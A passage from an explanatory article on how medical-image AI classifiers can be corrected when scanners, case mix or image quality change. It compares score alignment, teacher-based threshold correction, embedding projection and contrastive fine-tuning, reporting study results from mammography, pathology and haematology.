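Pseudo-labelling did slightly better with all the data but worse with few examples. It can also make a network badly overconfident. On a set of corrupted photographs in 100 classes, it raised accuracy from 36% to 62%, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 19 to 38 percentage points. Feature restoration raised accuracy to 69% and reduced the gap to 15 points.

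On Camelyon17, restoring the old features recovered most of the lost accuracy without any information about the new hospitals' diagnoses, as one would expect if the main problem was measurement. Accuracy was still about 10 points below the 99.3% the network had reached at its own hospital. Differences between patients or imperfect restoration could explain the remaining gap.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. Eastwood and colleagues tuned their method using labelled images from the new setting, which a hospital usually couldn't do. The classes were also balanced, so the test didn't cover a new hospital with fewer tumours. If a hospital has fewer tumours, its histograms should differ from the old ones, and forcing them to match would distort the features.

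### Aligning the scores

A simpler correction leaves the network alone and changes only its scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, replace each score from a new scanner with the score that had the same rank on the old one:

aligned score = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

F(s) is the share of scores no higher than s. If a score of 0.30 on the new scanner is higher than 95% of the scores there, and 95% of the scores on the old scanner were below 0.62, the method changes 0.30 to 0.62. Alignment keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUC.

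They trained a network on British mammograms and set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on machines from three other manufacturers. The table gives the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1):

| Machine | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, Britain | 0.599 | 0.594 |
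| GE, Britain | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment greatly improved the network's performance on the Hungarian machine. On the other two, it rebalanced sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed their sum. Alignment also improved calibration. On one unfamiliar scanner, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the original machine.

About 250 unlabelled examinations were enough for this, whereas setting a local threshold for Mia in Grampian took thousands of examinations and more than 200 confirmed cancers. Several members of the team worked for Kheiron, Mia's developer, and one of their simulations resembles what happened in Grampian. They simulated a sudden change from a software update by sharpening finished mammograms, which was in effect a corruption test. They then realigned the scores every week using the previous two weeks' images. The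 network soon returned to its intended balance, so the remedy for a new scanner also worked for this corruption.

Alignment depends on the case mix staying roughly the same. In the worked example above, benign slides average 40, malignant slides average 60 and the threshold is 50. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2% and the scanner stays the same, the hospital should flag about 12% of its slides instead of 18%. Alignment would force the share back to 18%, equivalent to lowering the threshold to about 47.7. The share of benign slides flagged would rise from 11% to 17%, and only one flagged slide in ten would be malignant.

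Roschewitz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a stable case mix in screening, where the expected rate of disease is known and usually similar across sites. If the new prevalence is known, they can resample the old scores to match it. But they warn against automatic alignment when nobody knows why the scores changed, and suggest waiting a few days so a person can look for other causes.

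### When the scanner and the case mix both change

The mitosis study by Gao and colleagues, from November 2026, shows what happens when that assumption fails. They wanted a network small enough to check every candidate cell on a slide for division, so they adapted H-Optimus-0, a foundation model, to the task and then trained a ResNet-18 to imitate it. This is called distillation, and the large model is the teacher.

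They then tested several corrections on scanners that neither network had trained on. To change the case mix, they removed cells at random until 20% or 60% of the remaining ones were dividing. The natural share was 35% to 43%, depending on the scanner. The table gives F1 scores:

| Correction | Natural mix | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| Score alignment | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
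| Prevalence correction | 0.552 | 0.411 | 0.705 |
| Matching the teacher | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
| Threshold chosen with new labels | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.842 |

F1 depends on the proportion of dividing cells, so the comparison is fair only within a column. With the natural proportion, score alignment worked almost as well as a threshold based on the correct labels, but with 20% or 60% dividing cells it was worse than no correction.

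Suppose that 38% of the cells in training were dividing and that alignment makes the network flag 38 of every 100 new cells as dividing. If only 20 of those 100 cells are dividing, at least 18 of the flags are false positives, and F1 can't exceed 0.69 even if the network finds every dividing cell.

Prevalence correction assumes the opposite, that any change in the scores comes from the case mix, and adjusts the probabilities to fit. On one Hamamatsu scanner, the network flagged 21% of the cells as dividing when 35% were, and three versions of the correction estimated the true share at 4% to 9%. On the other Hamamatsu scanner, the network flagged 58% when 38% were dividing, and the estimates were 61% to 67%. Each time, the correction treated the scanner's effect as a change in prevalence and made the error larger.

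These results are the best experimental reason to separate changes of instrument from changes in prevalence. Score alignment assumes that the case mix is unchanged, prevalence correction assumes that the scanner is unchanged, and either can do harm when its assumption is wrong. The results don't support separating changes of instrument from corruptions, because software that lowered every score would also be confused with a change in prevalence.

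Gao and colleagues' own method avoids both assumptions by using the teacher as a reference. The teacher and the small network both look at the same new cells. Software then adds one number, b, to all the small network's log-odds z, and chooses it so that the resulting probabilities p fit the teacher's probabilities q as well as possible:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z + b))

b minimises the average of −[q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)]

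If fewer of the new cells are dividing, the teacher's probabilities fall too, and b adjusts. With five images, containing about 150 cells in total, the method came within 0.005 of the best possible threshold. With one image, it reached an F1 of 0.740, while a threshold based on the correct answers for that image reached 0.646. The teacher classifies 80 cells a second, compared with about 23,000 for the small network, but it is needed only once per scanner.

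The method depends on a good teacher. With another foundation model, UNI, as the teacher, the method raised average F1 only from 0.716 to 0.720, and on the Aperio scanner it lowered F1 from 0.778 to 0.748. UNI's threshold was too low, so it flagged too many cells, and the small network learned to do the same. A hospital without labels could not easily detect this error.

AdaBN also improved this network, raising F1 from 0.725 to 0.772 on its own and to 0.777 with the teacher's correction. Retraining the network on the new images with the teacher's answers reached 0.788, and the teacher scored 0.814. Most of the small network's recoverable loss therefore came from stored averages and a misplaced threshold. The study is limited as evidence about scanners because it covers one organ and three scanners, each with different patients.

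### Removing the scanner from the embeddings

Researchers who use a foundation model can correct its embeddings instead. If a scanner moved every embedding by the same amount, they could find the directions in which the averages of the scanners differ and remove them. For three such directions, u₁, u₂ and u₃, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the corrected embedding is:

h′ = h − (h · u₁)u₁ − (h · u₂)u₂ − (h · u₃)u₃

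Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tried this on white blood cells. They used four public collections from different devices, so the collection averages could differ in at most three directions. Classifiers trained on one collection had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the five cell types) of at least 0.98 on that collection, but 34% to 72% lower on the other three.

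Removing the three directions and retraining the classifiers raised macro-F1 on the other collections by 0.063 on average, a small part of the loss, without lowering it on the original one. The gain was 0.145 for DINOv2-S, a general image model, between 0.01 and 0.05 for the DinoBloom models, which specialise in blood cells, and about zero for BiomedCLIP. A fixed offset therefore explains some of the shift, but the change of collection must also have affected different cells in different ways. The collections come from different laboratories and patients as well as different devices, so the directions that Sharma and Tapadiva removed may not reflect the scanner alone.

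Simulated changes of stain hardly affected DinoBloom, but it did badly on one of the real collections, where it mistook most lymphocytes for neutrophils. A corruption test would not have revealed this problem.

A related correction recentres and rescales the new embeddings to match the averages and spreads of the old ones. The case mix can undermine this correction too. Most white cells in blood are neutrophils, so the average embedding of a blood sample is close to that of a neutrophil. Recentring helped when the five cell types were equally common, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 when the mix was like that of ordinary blood.

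Sharma and Tapadiva used the classifier to predict each cell's type, averaged the embeddings within each of the five types, and then averaged the five means. Suppose a feature is 10 for neutrophils and 0 for lymphocytes. In a sample with 80% neutrophils and 20% lymphocytes, the ordinary average is 8, and with equal numbers it is 5. The average of the two type means is 5 in both samples, as long as the predictions are right.

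With this change, the correction raised average macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of collection and case mix, by 0.059 overall. Using the true cell types instead of guesses would have increased the gain to 0.098. A standard prevalence correction made results worse in all 18 combinations, and such corrections also failed in the mitosis study.

Calibration on the other collections remained poor after the new correction, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 0.35 to 0.29. The gap on the original collection was 0.004.

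Correction doesn't have to remove every trace of the scanner. Gao and colleagues could identify the training scanner almost perfectly from the features of all four teachers, including the ones that coped best with new scanners. Sharma and Tapadiva found no relation between how easily a classifier could recognise the collection and how much performance fell.

### Fine-tuning on matched images

A more thorough remedy is to change the foundation model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses PLISM, the collection of the same tissues prepared with 13 stains and imaged on seven scanners. The method, SPECTRA, trains added weights that amount to less than 5% of the model's size, and it needs no diagnoses.

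At each step it takes 900 tissue locations in two versions, each with its own combination of stain and scanner. For every tile in one version, the model has to find the same location among the 900 tiles of the other. In simplified form, the penalty for location i is:

loss = −ln [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ exp(s_ij/τ) ], summed over all 900 candidates j

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between tile i in the first version and tile j in the second, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The penalty is small when the matching tile is much more similar to tile i than the other candidates are. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so only the tissue helps to identify the match.

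After this training, all seven models were tested on scanners and stains left out of training. They picked the right location from 256 candidates at least 99% of the time when the scanner changed and 88% to 93% of the time when the stain changed. Their PathoROB robustness index also rose, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Virchow2. Those gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. The average AUC on 38 whole-slide classification tasks is better evidence, and it rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

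The fine-tuning also made some results worse. Calibration error rose for four of the seven models on a set of standard tests. On one dataset of tissue types from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The fine-tuning may have stopped the models from using the contributing hospital as a shortcut, or it may have removed useful information about the disease, and the experiments don't show which. The second explanation is plausible because the different stains are on neighbouring sections, and training a model to treat those sections as identical could teach it to ignore real differences between them.

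Filiot and colleagues report similar gains for their ten fine-tuned models, whose average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Calibration improved for five models and worsened for the other five. According to the SPECTRA paper, Filiot's team had not disclosed their training method by September 2026, so others could not check or repeat it.

Plots of Phikon-v2's embeddings give evidence about the cause of the shift in Camelyon17. Before fine-tuning, slides from the three hospitals that used a 3DHistech scanner formed one cluster, although each hospital had its own patients. Slides from the hospitals with Hamamatsu and Philips scanners formed two separate clusters. This suggests that the scanner influenced the embeddings more than the laboratory or the patients did. After fine-tuning, the slides grouped by whether they contained tumour, with the hospitals mixed together. None of the five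 hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

Training on matched pairs is possible for changes of instrument because a laboratory can scan the same slide on two scanners. It is also possible for corruptions, since the undamaged original is always available. But there is no equivalent training for population shift, because nobody can obtain the same tumour from a different patient.

### Identifying which shift has occurred

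The wrong correction can do harm, so a hospital needs to know what has changed before it chooses one. The procedure from Roschewitz's group, described above, first adjusts for a possible change in prevalence. If the embeddings still differ, it reports a change in the images. It then checks the model's scores, and if they differed before the adjustment but not after it, it also reports a change in prevalence.

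Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance*, tested it on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina:

| Actual shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence only | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or collection only | 500 (for mammography, 250 examinations) | 89% |
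| Prevalence together with scanner, collection or sex | 1,000 | 85% |

In the later published version, which used a slightly different set of tests, Roschewitz and colleagues report that the procedure was right in 91% of tests of prevalence shifts with 500 images. Combined shifts, in which the scanner and the prevalence changed together, were the hardest. The procedure was right in all the retinal tests of these shifts, but in only 77% of the chest X-ray tests and 79% of the mammogram tests.

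The method gives the same result for a new ratio of women to men as for a change of instrument, so these figures don't show that it can recognise a change of instrument. In the retinal tests, the supposed change of equipment was a change in the mix of three collections from India, France and the United States, so the patients changed too. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects of equipment from those of patients would require more information, such as records of age and sex.

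The estimate of prevalence can also go wrong for the same reason that the prevalence corrections failed in the mitosis study. It comes from the model's scores, so a scanner that changes the scores can distort it, and the procedure might then report a change in prevalence that never happened. This was uncommon in the tests, but the scanner shifts tested mostly changed the proportions of scanners already in the collection. For chest X-rays, for example, the share from one of two scanners went from 42% to 25% or 75%. Replacing a hospital's only scanner is a much larger change.

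Equipment records can identify the cause in some cases, as the dates of the software updates did in Grampian. A pathology laboratory can also keep a few slides and rescan them regularly. If their scores change, the cause can't be new patients, and the laboratory only has to rule out fading.
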